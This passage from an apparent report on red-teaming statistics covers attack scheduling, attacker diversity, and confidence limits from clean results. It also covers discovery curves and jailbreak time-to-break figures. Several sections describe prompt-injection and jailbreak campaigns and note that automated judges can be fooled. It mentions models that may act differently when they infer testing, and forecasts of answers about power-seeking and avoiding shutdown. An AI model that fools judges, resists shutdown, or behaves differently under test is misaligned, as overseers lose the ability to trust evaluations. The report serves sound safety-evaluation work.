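The third plan also makes it easier to match testers to targets. An automated attacker can help scout the 24 outsider cells while a person checks its results. Independent specialists with inside access can take most of the 300 follow-up hours. Fraud experts should help with the five cells where the user is the attacker. People should also do more of the work that least suits an automated attacker. For GPT-Red, that would be images, long conversations and jailbreaks. Someone who didn't design the fix should do the retests.

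### Letting results choose the next test

Scouting helps only if testers change their plans in response to what they find. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system of the same name that automates this process, and reports tests of it on language models and on agents with simulated tools. One model writes a test, the target responds, and another model judges the result. The system then uses the results so far to choose what to test next.

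CART begins by testing each of 12 categories of risk, such as prompt injection, permission creep and goal drift. After that, it mostly chooses categories by a method called Thompson sampling. If a category has had n tests and f failures, CART draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

and tests the category with the highest number. The average draw is (f + 1)/(n + 2). For a category with three failures in ten tests, that is 0.33. For one with no failures in ten tests it is 0.08, and for an untested category it is 0.5. CART therefore returns often to known weaknesses without abandoning the categories it has barely tried. By default, it also tries to base every fourth test on a known case, and it requires new tests to differ from earlier ones in ways such as language, setting or the agent's role.

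In every comparison that Zhang and colleagues could make, CART found a higher rate of failures than replaying known test cases, and the failures were more serious on average. It worked for tool-using agents as well as for models that only produce text. This is good evidence that the order of testing matters. But because CART searches for flaws, the failure rate it finds is not an estimate of how often the agent will fail in use.

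CART also classifies each test by which of nine abilities it exercises, which gives a grid of 108 cells. Its budgets were 1,000 tests for text and 3,200 for agents. Spread evenly, that is about nine tests per cell for text and 30 for agents, so even an automated system can't test every cell very deeply.

The sampling rule counts failures but ignores how serious they are, so ten spoiled summaries would attract more testing than one leaked password. To fix this, a developer should weight each failure by its harm before relying on the method. If the agent almost never fails, there is little data to guide the rule and it will tend to spread tests evenly, so people would have to choose where to concentrate them.

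Someone also has to check the automated judge's verdicts. When other models reviewed CART's verdicts, they mostly agreed on whether a test had failed, but were less consistent about how serious the failure was. Nasr and colleagues found that automated judges can be fooled, and checked their successful attacks by hand. Part of the 500 hours should therefore go to reading logs, including a sample of the attacks that the judge marked as unsuccessful.

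### One attack found thousands of times

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, Help Net Security, November 2026) reported on a study in which a larger collection of successful attacks produced a weaker defence. The study, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on the same 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282.

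The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tested both versions with three kinds of attack not used in training. They repeated this with a second model, Llama-8B, and with a second training method in which the model imitates examples of good behaviour. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's larger collection |
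|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trial and error | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-8B, trial and error | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |

The larger collection did worse in three of the four cases, but two of those differences are only one or two tasks and could easily be chance. Zorz also points out that the 40 tasks were known weak spots, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. The safest conclusion is that thousands of extra attacks brought no clear benefit, which still counts against using the number of attacks as a measure of effort.

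He and colleagues think the attackers kept reusing a few techniques with different wording. To check, they sorted the successful attacks by technique and scored, from 0 to 1, how well each attacker's techniques explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stayed flat or fell after roughly the first fifth of its run. PIPETTE, their own system, gives the attacker an extra reward for a successful attack that uses a new technique, and it reached about 0.60. A language model assigned these scores, and PIPETTE's attacker trains on a version of the same measure, so some of its advantage may come from learning what the grading model scores highly.

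Its training results are more convincing. Attackers who could revise their attempts about 250 times per task hijacked at most 10% of the same 40 tasks on the three PIPETTE-trained models that faced them. This result also reflects a better training method, so variety doesn't explain all of the improvement.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tracked this narrowing during training. The experiment trained an attacker and a defender against each other in three separate runs and measured how much the attacker's attempts at the same goal differed from one another. By the end, this variety had fallen by 37% to 39%, while the share of goals the attacker achieved on its first attempt had risen from almost none to between 58% and 85%. Someone tracking only the success rate would have seen improvement and missed the loss of variety.

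The size of the fall is less certain than the narrow range suggests. Attacks grew longer during training, and longer texts tend to score as more alike. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the fall was only 28% to 32%. He also decided to stop training after seeing earlier results, which can make the final ones look stronger than they are. The experiment covered 26 goals and two small open models, and it used single-message jailbreaks, so it didn't test agents.

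The three runs also narrowed in different ways. In one, a single family of techniques accounted for 79% of successes by the end, while in another no family exceeded 32%. In two runs the variety of techniques rose before it fell, so a developer who checked only early in training could have missed the narrowing. Developers who use this kind of attacker should measure variety throughout training. They could also restart the attacker several times, since different runs may settle on different techniques.

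OpenAI met the same problem while developing GPT-Red. When trained against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders with different strengths encouraged it to look for each one's weakness, and attacks that worked on one often failed on others. A smaller developer could copy this cheaply by running its attacker against several versions of the agent, each with different safeguards.

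Human testers can fall into the same habit, especially if the developer pays them for each success. Nasr and colleagues tried to prevent this in their competition by rewarding shorter attacks, which encouraged entrants to keep experimenting after their first success. A developer could instead pay the full rate only for the first attack that uses a new technique or reaches a new cell of the grid.

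Whoever does the testing, the report should group successful attacks by technique and give the number of groups, the cells each technique reached and the hours spent finding it. Without this grouping, "we found and fixed 7,000 attacks" might describe 7,000 separate problems or five. Similarly, 1,000 versions of one failed attack are much weaker evidence of safety than 1,000 unrelated failed attacks.

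## Working out what a clean result shows

A test or campaign has a clean result when it finds no failure of the kind sought. A clean result can rule out high failure rates, and a developer can calculate which rates it would rule out before running the test. That calculation is easy, but deciding what counts as a trial and whether the trials resemble what attackers will do is harder.

### The rule of three

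Suppose an agent has the same chance p of failing each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as the failure rate rises. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

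p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n independent trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If none of 1,500 patients has a stroke, for example, the drug could still cause strokes in up to 1 patient in 500.

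The result is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. The 95% means that an agent that failed more often than the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being safe, because that also depends on how likely it was, before the test, that the agent was unsafe.

The 48-day plan for the email agent allowed 320 attempts to steal private data. If all 320 failed, the attacks' true success rate could still be 1 in 107, well above the target of 1 in 1,825. Supporting that target would take about 5,500 attempts without a success, or 137 tester-days at 40 attempts a day.

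### How much evidence a release needs

The rule of three limits the failure rate but doesn't tell a developer whether to release. Kaur connects the two by comparing an agent with an unacceptable failure rate, p_u, to one with an acceptable rate, p_s. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance that the bad agent would pass divided by the chance that the good one would:

Λ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

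A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence. A ratio of 0.1 cuts the odds that the agent is bad to a tenth. Kaur's example is a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. If the bad rate is 0.1% and the good rate is 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would still see a 44% chance that the agent was bad.

If the developer needs the ratio to be no higher than some threshold τ, the number of trials must be at least

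n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]

Kaur derives the threshold from the cost of each mistake. Let L be the cost of releasing a bad agent divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a good one, and let O be the odds before testing that the agent is bad. The clean result changes those odds to O × Λ, and release is the better choice when O × Λ × L is no more than 1. The threshold is therefore

τ = 1/(L × O)

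If a bad release would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the odds are even before testing, τ is 0.01. The table gives the number of independent clean trials needed for several standards. In each case, the good agent fails half as often as the bad one.

| Unacceptable failure rate | Bad agent passes less than 5% of the time | Odds of a bad agent halve | Odds fall tenfold | Odds fall a hundredfold |
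|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The 5% column is the rule of three in reverse. The largest of the eight public test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 questions, so these sets are big enough for many claims about a 1% failure rate but far too small for claims about a 0.001% rate.

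For the email agent's target of 1 in 1,825, a cost ratio of 100 and even odds would require about 16,800 clean trials. If earlier evidence had already made the agent ten times more likely to be good than bad, 8,400 would be enough. The formula is only as reliable as those two inputs. A developer who sets the cost ratio at 5 and the odds at 1 to 10 gets a threshold of 2 and can release the agent without any testing. Someone with no stake in the launch should choose both numbers before the results come in.

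Kaur shows that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure. If the bad agent fails 1% of the time, it should fail about five times in 520 trials, so a clean result would be surprising. By Kaur's measure, it carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. Below a failure rate of about 0.13%, a single failure is the stronger evidence, and at 0.001% it carries about 266 times as much as a clean result. Developers can therefore learn a lot from clean tests for common failures, but for the rarest ones Kaur advises them to stop building larger test sets and rely on other kinds of evidence.

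### A campaign is one trial

All these numbers assume independent trials, and Kaur's main warning is against miscounting them. Each prompt in a fixed list of unrelated prompts is a trial, but a hundred attacks by an adaptive attacker are only one, Kaur argues, because the attempts depend on one another. To run another independent trial, the evaluator has to start again with a different tester or random seed and carry nothing over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting every attempt as a trial.

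With so few trials, 3/n is too rough and the exact limit is better:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The table applies it to campaigns, using the 40 hours that FAR.AI spent on ChatGPT agent as the length of each.

| Independent clean campaigns | Highest plausible chance that the next one succeeds | Hours of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 40 |
| 3 | 63% | 120 |
| 10 | 26% | 400 |
| 59 | 5% | 2,360 |
| 299 | 1% | 11,960 |

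After ten independent campaigns have failed, the chance that the next one succeeds could still be as high as 26%, though it may be close to zero. Few developers pay for even ten separate campaigns by skilled people.

If each of the 2,638 failed attempts in OpenAI's 100 automated campaigns against Dots were an independent trial, the success rate per attempt would be below about 0.11%. If each campaign is counted as one trial instead, the chance that a campaign succeeds could be as high as 3%. Even 100 may overstate the number of independent trials, because the same attacker ran every campaign and could have missed the same weaknesses each time.

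Long campaigns are still useful under Kaur's rule, even though 40 hours and 4,000 hours both count as one trial. The limit applies to campaigns like the ones that found no flaw, so ten clean campaigns of 400 hours each give the same 26% limit as ten shorter ones, but for a much more determined attacker. Longer campaigns are also more likely to find a flaw if there is one, and a developer can measure how much more likely.

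### Checking that the testers could have succeeded

A red-teaming campaign that finds no problems is informative only if it would probably have found them in an unsafe agent. An inexperienced team might find nothing in almost any agent. Medical reviewers have a similar concern about trials that report no side effects. For these trials, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients took part and for how long.

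Testers can check this with a positive control, a target that they know is breakable. The developer might give them an agent with its safeguards removed, or one with a deliberately planted weakness, without telling them which agent is which. The share of campaigns that break it is an estimate of q₁, the chance that a campaign succeeds against a bad agent. The calculation also needs q₀, the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio for n clean campaigns is then

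Λ = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n

If a campaign breaks 90% of bad agents and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure to break an agent cuts the odds that it is bad by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed test set would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a 0.1% failure rate. Skilled attackers can therefore provide far more evidence than a long list of prompts, even though each of their campaigns counts as only one trial.

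The gap between how often a campaign breaks bad agents and how often it breaks acceptable ones matters more than its success rate. If it breaks 90% of bad agents and 85% of acceptable ones, five failures in a row reduce the odds that the agent is bad by less than a factor of eight. If it breaks both equally often, its failure is no evidence either way. Most red teams report only how often they succeed, so readers can't tell which case applies.

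The control also has to be about as hard to break as an agent with the flaw that the developer fears. The attacks in Anthropic's browser test succeeded against Mythos 5 only when it ran without its safeguards. This shows that the attacks could work, but not that they would have exposed a small gap in the safeguards. Suppose testers break an unprotected agent in 90% of campaigns, a subtly flawed one in 20% and an acceptable one in 10%. It would then take 20 clean campaigns to cut the odds of a subtle flaw tenfold, but a developer who used the 90% figure would think that two were enough.

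Kaur adds that a model may behave differently when it infers that someone is testing it. The control would then make the testers seem better at finding flaws in the real target than they are. Kaur says laboratories routinely build suitable controls but almost never publish how often their testers break them.

### Correcting for related prompts

Fixed test sets also contain fewer independent trials than they appear to, because their makers often write many versions of the same prompt. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

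design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in each family, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 1,000 prompts give an effective sample size of about 526. With 25 prompts per family and the same correlation, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size falls to about 294.

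Even a tiny correlation matters when there are many attempts per family. In the Sonnet 5 coding test with thinking and no added safeguards, about 25 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, all in seven of the 40 scenarios. If those seven were equally weak and the other 33 were completely safe, the correlation would be only about 0.015. With 200 attempts per scenario, that makes the design effect about 4, so the 8,000 attempts provide about as much information as roughly 2,000 independent ones.

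The effect on a clean result can be even larger. Suppose the 16,600 failed attack emails in OpenAI's other test of Dots used 50 basic techniques, with a correlation of 0.1 between emails that used the same one. The design effect would be 34 and the effective sample about 490. The highest plausible success rate would rise from about 1 in 5,500 to 1 in 160. OpenAI doesn't report the number of techniques, so outsiders can't calculate the actual correction. This method is also an approximation, and Kaur recommends that published limits use a statistical model that represents the dependence directly.

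Developers can make the correction impossible by counting in the wrong unit. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response that evaluators judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but counted only the prompts. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce a harmful response, but not the share of responses that users would find harmful.

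### Why testing alone can't show very low failure rates

Engineers of safety-critical software ran into these limits decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy until it failed would take an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testing ten copies at once would still take about 114,000 years.

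AI agents are easier to test in this respect. A developer can run 10,000 copies at once, whereas Butler and Finelli wrote that the systems they had in mind were usually too expensive to test more than ten. They also made an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. An agent that receives one hostile email a week is a slow system in this sense, and its developer can send it thousands in an afternoon.

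Being able to run many tests doesn't remove the problem, though. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on two decades of debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They noted that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubts were now whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program judging the results could be trusted. If an automated judge misses half of an agent's failures at random, the developer needs twice as many clean trials to have the same confidence. More trials won't help with a kind of data theft that the judge can't recognise at all.

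Testing each safeguard separately can replace a huge test of the whole product only if the safeguards fail independently. If three layers each miss 1 attack in 100, and their failures are independent, only one attack in a million gets through. About 300 clean trials per layer could then replace 3 million for the whole product. Butler and Finelli rejected the same shortcut for aircraft software, where engineers hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail on different inputs. They cited an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An agent's filters may share weaknesses too, especially if the developer trained them on the same attacks.

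Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explained in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if a system has run for t hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, it has about a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. By the same reasoning, an agent that had resisted 16,600 representative attack emails would have only an even chance of resisting all of the next 16,600, which is about a month's worth for the email agent.

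They also showed that a short test adds little to what an assessor already believes. Suppose a system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. After a clean test, an assessor can conclude that the system meets the requirement only if they were almost convinced of it beforehand.

### Using earlier evidence

Littlewood and Strigini considered the developer's record as one source of such a strong belief. If all n of a developer's previous products met the standard, and there is no other information, the chance that the next one does is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next product falls short. Even this is optimistic for AI agents, because each new model may differ a lot from the last, and perhaps nobody measured whether the earlier ones met the standard.

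Later researchers worked out how to use such evidence cautiously. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks assessors only for beliefs that they can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that the system meets its design goal". It then fills in everything else in the way that makes the test results least reassuring. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to self-driving cars. Let p be the failure rate to rule out, ε the stricter rate that engineers aimed for, and θ the confidence before testing that they achieved it. For a test with no failures and a 95% standard, the number of trials needed is

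n = ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set p to the rate of deaths per mile for human drivers and chose a goal 100 times stricter. The last column applies the same formula to the email agent's limit of 1 in 1,825, again with a goal 100 times stricter.

| Confidence before testing that the system meets its goal | Miles needed without a death | Clean attacks needed for the email agent |
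|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 1,400 |
| 10% | 476 million | 9,500 |
| Not used (rule of three) | 275 million | 5,500 |

Strong earlier evidence cuts the testing needed by about three-quarters, but with weak evidence the cautious method requires more testing than the rule of three. The method therefore helps only if the confidence in the earlier evidence is justified. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence might come from a simple safety system that engineers can check by conventional means, such as one that brings the car to a stop. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a permission limit enforced by ordinary software. It would be much harder to justify 90% confidence in a model's own resistance to prompt injection.

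Updating a system weakens the evidence from its earlier clean results. Suppose a car has driven its 69 million miles without a death and the company then changes the software. If assessors are 99% confident that the new version is at least as safe, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death. If they are only 80% confident, it needs 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. Agent developers often replace the underlying model after a few months, so their clean results may lose value just as quickly.

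Two warnings apply even to this cautious approach. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier findings that small departures from independence can change the conclusions significantly. Their later paper, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), shows that counting failures without recording their types can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. An agent's test log should therefore record a leaked password and a needless refusal as different types of failure.

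### When an attacker chooses the inputs

All of these methods treat failures as random, but attackers look for the inputs that cause them. Anderson and Needham found in *Programming Satan's Computer* that this makes even tiny programs hard to get right. Protocols that identify users by exchanging only two to five messages often proved flawed years after publication, because an opponent could alter the messages at will. Schneier contrasts this in *Security Engineering* with ordinary reliability, where a program has to survive only random errors.

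Suppose one in every million emails in a large collection always makes an agent leak data. A test of 300,000 emails drawn at random from that collection has a 74% chance of finding no such email. The developer could then correctly report that random emails succeed less than once in 100,000 tries. But an attacker who discovers one that works can send it to everyone, and it will work every time. Kaur makes the general point that without some reason to think the test inputs resemble those in use, a clean result places no limit on the failure rate after release.

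Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, concluded that security metrics were "chimeras for the foreseeable future". In his view, software is so brittle that each layer of defence has close to zero strength, and adding layers doesn't help. This is a good argument against giving an agent a single security score. It is less persuasive against a narrower claim about how much work an attack takes, since some agents clearly take longer to break than others.

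Littlewood and other researchers explored such claims in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, treating a security breach as the counterpart of a system failure. They called the work tentative. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* discusses using the attacker's effort as the variable in such a model, taking into account education, skill and experience. In red teaming, the random event would be which attacker arrives, rather than which email, and each campaign would sample one attacker. A developer could then say, for example, "An attacker with these skills, this access and 40 hours has less than a 26% chance of success."

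That is a meaningful claim, but a weak one for a popular product. Suppose 100 attackers, each as capable as the testers, each spend 40 hours on the agent. The chance that any of them succeeds stays below 5% only if each attacker's chance is below about 1 in 2,000. Testers would need more than 5,800 independent clean campaigns, or about 234,000 hours of testing, to support that figure.

No developer could test that much before each release, so for the worst harms developers need protection that doesn't depend on the model resisting every attack. Littlewood and Strigini described a similar policy in the UK nuclear industry. Under its guidelines, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, so the industry also had to rely on separate safety mechanisms.

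## Deciding when to stop

Most red-teaming campaigns find flaws, and the developer then has to decide whether to pay for more testing. The record of findings can help. If testers find fewer new flaws each week, there may be few left to find, or the testers may just be running out of ideas.

### Discovery curves

A discovery curve plots the number of distinct flaws against the hours that testers have spent. Software engineers have fitted such curves since the 1970s, using what they call reliability growth models. One of the simplest, the Goel-Okumoto model, assumes that testers find flaws at a rate proportional to the number remaining. If the product starts with a flaws, and b is the hourly rate at which testers find any particular one, the expected number after t hours is

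a × (1 − e^(−bt))

Suppose the email agent's testers find 20 distinct flaws in their first 100 hours and 10 more in the next 100. The discovery rate has halved, so the model estimates a total of 40 flaws. That leaves 10 still to be found, and another 100 hours of testing should find about five of them.

The model assumes all flaws are equally hard to find, which makes its estimates optimistic. Suppose the agent also has 20 subtle flaws that each take an average of 2,000 hours to find. Testers would find only about two of them in 200 hours on average, so these flaws would barely affect the curve. Testing effort also has to be steady, because a curve plotted against weeks will flatten if half the team goes on holiday.

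### Counting flaws like species

In fuzzing, a program tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Böhme (2018) noted in *STADS* that people decided when to stop fuzzing mostly by experience and guesswork, and he borrowed a better method from ecology. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest will miss many rare species, but can use the rare ones in the sample to estimate how many were missed. Böhme treats each test input as an insect and each kind of program behaviour, such as a particular bug, as a species.

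Suppose the 200 hours on the email agent produced 60 reports of successful attacks, covering 30 distinct flaws. Testers reported 12 of the flaws once, 8 twice and the other 10 at least three times. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next report reveals a new flaw is the number of flaws seen once divided by the number of reports:

12/60 = 20%

Flaws seen only once were nearly missed, so if there are many of them, the testers probably missed others. By the same estimate, the 30 known flaws account for about 80% of the successful attacks that similar testers would make, so fixing all 30 would stop roughly that share. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that the estimate works however common or rare each flaw is.

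The Chao estimate of the total uses the flaws seen twice as well:

30 + 12²/(2 × 8) = 39

About nine flaws therefore remain undiscovered. A related formula predicts that another 60 reports would reveal six or seven of them. These estimates are rough because there is so little data. The chance that the next report reveals a new flaw has a 95% range of about 3% to 37%, and the total number of flaws has a range of about 32 to 64. Statisticians also regard the Chao figure as closer to a minimum, because a sample may contain no trace of extremely rare flaws.

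Böhme tested the estimates by fuzzing six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months. They were reasonably accurate and improved as testing continued, even though the fuzzer adapted its inputs to what it had already found. This is encouraging, but a human red team may file 60 reports, far fewer than the millions of inputs a fuzzer can generate.

Red teams also tend to break the method's assumptions:

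- Testers have to keep reporting flaws that others have already found. If they share their findings and move on, or the developer throws duplicates away, almost every flaw will appear to be a rare one.
- The agent has to stay the same while the count runs. If the developer fixes each flaw at once, nobody can report it twice, and the Chao formula then divides by zero.
- Someone has to decide which reports describe the same flaw. Counting each rewording separately would make the supply of flaws look endless.
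- The testers' methods have to stay the same, with each report an independent draw from the flaws those methods can find.

A developer could meet these conditions by freezing one version of the agent for two weeks and having several testers work on it independently. The developer should also count severe flaws separately from the rest.

An automated attacker can make the estimates misleadingly low. Tava trained an attacker whose attacks grew more alike as they became more successful. An attacker that repeats a few techniques will soon stop finding new flaws, so the Good-Turing estimate will approach zero even though other kinds of flaw remain.

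### How a new technique resets the curve

The estimate of 39 covers only flaws that these testers could find with these methods. Suppose they attack the email agent only with text until the chance of finding a new flaw falls to 2%. One of them then tries putting instructions in images, and the first ten successful attacks reveal nine new flaws, eight of which appear only once. For image attacks alone, the chance that the next report reveals a new flaw is 80%. The 2% estimate was correct, but only for text attacks.

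The same happened with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Testers found that previously known jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on a cybersecurity benchmark, and systematic variations of established attacks also failed. A curve based on those tests would have been flat, but OpenAI did find jailbreaks, only by searching for new techniques.

Results for two Anthropic models also depended on the type of attack. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four families of automated jailbreak on 7,826 harmful requests. Most successes came from attackers that kept revising their attempts, while fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked.

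Developers should therefore keep a separate curve for each technique and, when one flattens, change technique before they consider stopping. A fresh team with different expertise is a good check. If its first 20 reports contain nothing new, that is much better evidence for stopping than another 20 such reports from the original team.

### Forecasting from failed attacks

An attack that fails once may succeed if someone repeats it often enough. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this to predict failures that testers haven't yet seen. They measure the probability that each test prompt produces the harmful behaviour, then estimate how high that probability will be for the worst prompt in a much larger deployment.

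1. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, calculate the share of test prompts that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of that share.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use. Convert the score at that point back into a probability.

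If the line has slope A and intercept B, the predicted score Q for the worst of n prompts satisfies

−ln n = AQ + B

The corresponding probability is e^(−e^(−Q)). The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict floods larger than any on record.

In this invented example, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 prompts and the last two are forecasts.

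| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst one succeeds on a single try |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no successful attacks. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 1 in 333 on the average success rate, but the result would not show that some prompts were much more dangerous than others.

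Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used as few as 100 prompts to predict the worst result among up to 90,000. Of the forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true probability, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some must have been badly wrong. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error because it gives a developer false confidence.

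Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would produce one harmful sentence. Researchers can calculate this directly if they have access to the model's internal probabilities. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each prompt and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

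The method can also predict failures that occur without an attacker. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet written instructions for jobs such as sales or medicine, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the worst result were off by an average of 5 percentage points, but by 14 points when no test had yet produced the bad answer, which is the case developers most need to forecast. An agent's answers to such questions may also differ from what it does with real tools.

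A test of 1,000 attacks could support a forecast for the 182,500 planted instructions that the email agent meets in a year. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to about a thousand times the size of the test, so this is within their range. But they assumed that the prompts in use would resemble those in the test, and that attackers wouldn't adapt. Real attackers do adapt, so the forecast is more useful for deciding to continue testing than for deciding to stop. The agent isn't ready if even attacks that haven't been adapted are likely to succeed within a year.

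OpenAI has since used a different method to forecast ordinary misbehaviour. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past ChatGPT conversations and had the new model rewrite the last reply. It estimated that 8.6 replies per 100,000 would break its harassment policy. To check the method, OpenAI simulated the older GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's actual record. The typical error was a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer problems. The method is far more accurate than the attack forecasts, but it can't predict a new attack because it replays what users have already done.

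### How long experts take to break in

A developer could stop once skilled testers take long enough to break the safeguards, instead of counting flaws. This fits OpenAI's stated aim for both GPT-5.6 and Astra of making attackers spend considerable time and effort to find a universal jailbreak. OpenAI doesn't specify how much time would be enough.

The best public figures come from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. Testers compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first, using a publicly known weakness. Finding one in the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

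| System | Type of misuse | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| First system in the comparison | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Second system, released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours, in every round |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from The Decoder, which also reports that the institute couldn't verify OpenAI's final fix. The table doesn't show a clear trend, because the type of misuse changes and the testers had unusually detailed access to GPT-5.6's safeguards and another year of practice. Each time in the table also comes from a single campaign, and another team might have been much faster or slower.

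Resistance to jailbreaks varied nearly as much within a single year as it improved over time. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) of UK AISI reported that one model took five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. A developer that uses a time limit therefore needs a separate one for each kind of harm. It also can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak, because AISI found almost no relationship between capability and resistance to attack. AISI attributes most of the difference in resistance to how much companies invest in defences.

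The series may not continue. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that UK AISI would not get access to new models from either company. OpenAI's card for Astra gives no comparable time from UK AISI.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) measures how much money it takes to jailbreak a model. FAR.AI used an automated toolkit to combine known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cyber attacks. Breaking Grok 4.5 in every area tested cost $58, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

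The $14,000 figure is the cost of one method of attack. At about the same time, UK AISI's experts were finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 within hours. Even at $500 an hour, a ten-hour search would cost $5,000. The experts had inside access that ordinary attackers lack, but FAR.AI says that its figures assume a low-effort attacker and that its result does not certify safety.

### Safety or only delay

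Safeguards that take longer to break mostly delay attackers. UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so a system that withstands seven hours of attack could still be broken in the eighth. The institute argues that good safeguards can create an "adaptation buffer", which is time for defenders to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes widely available.

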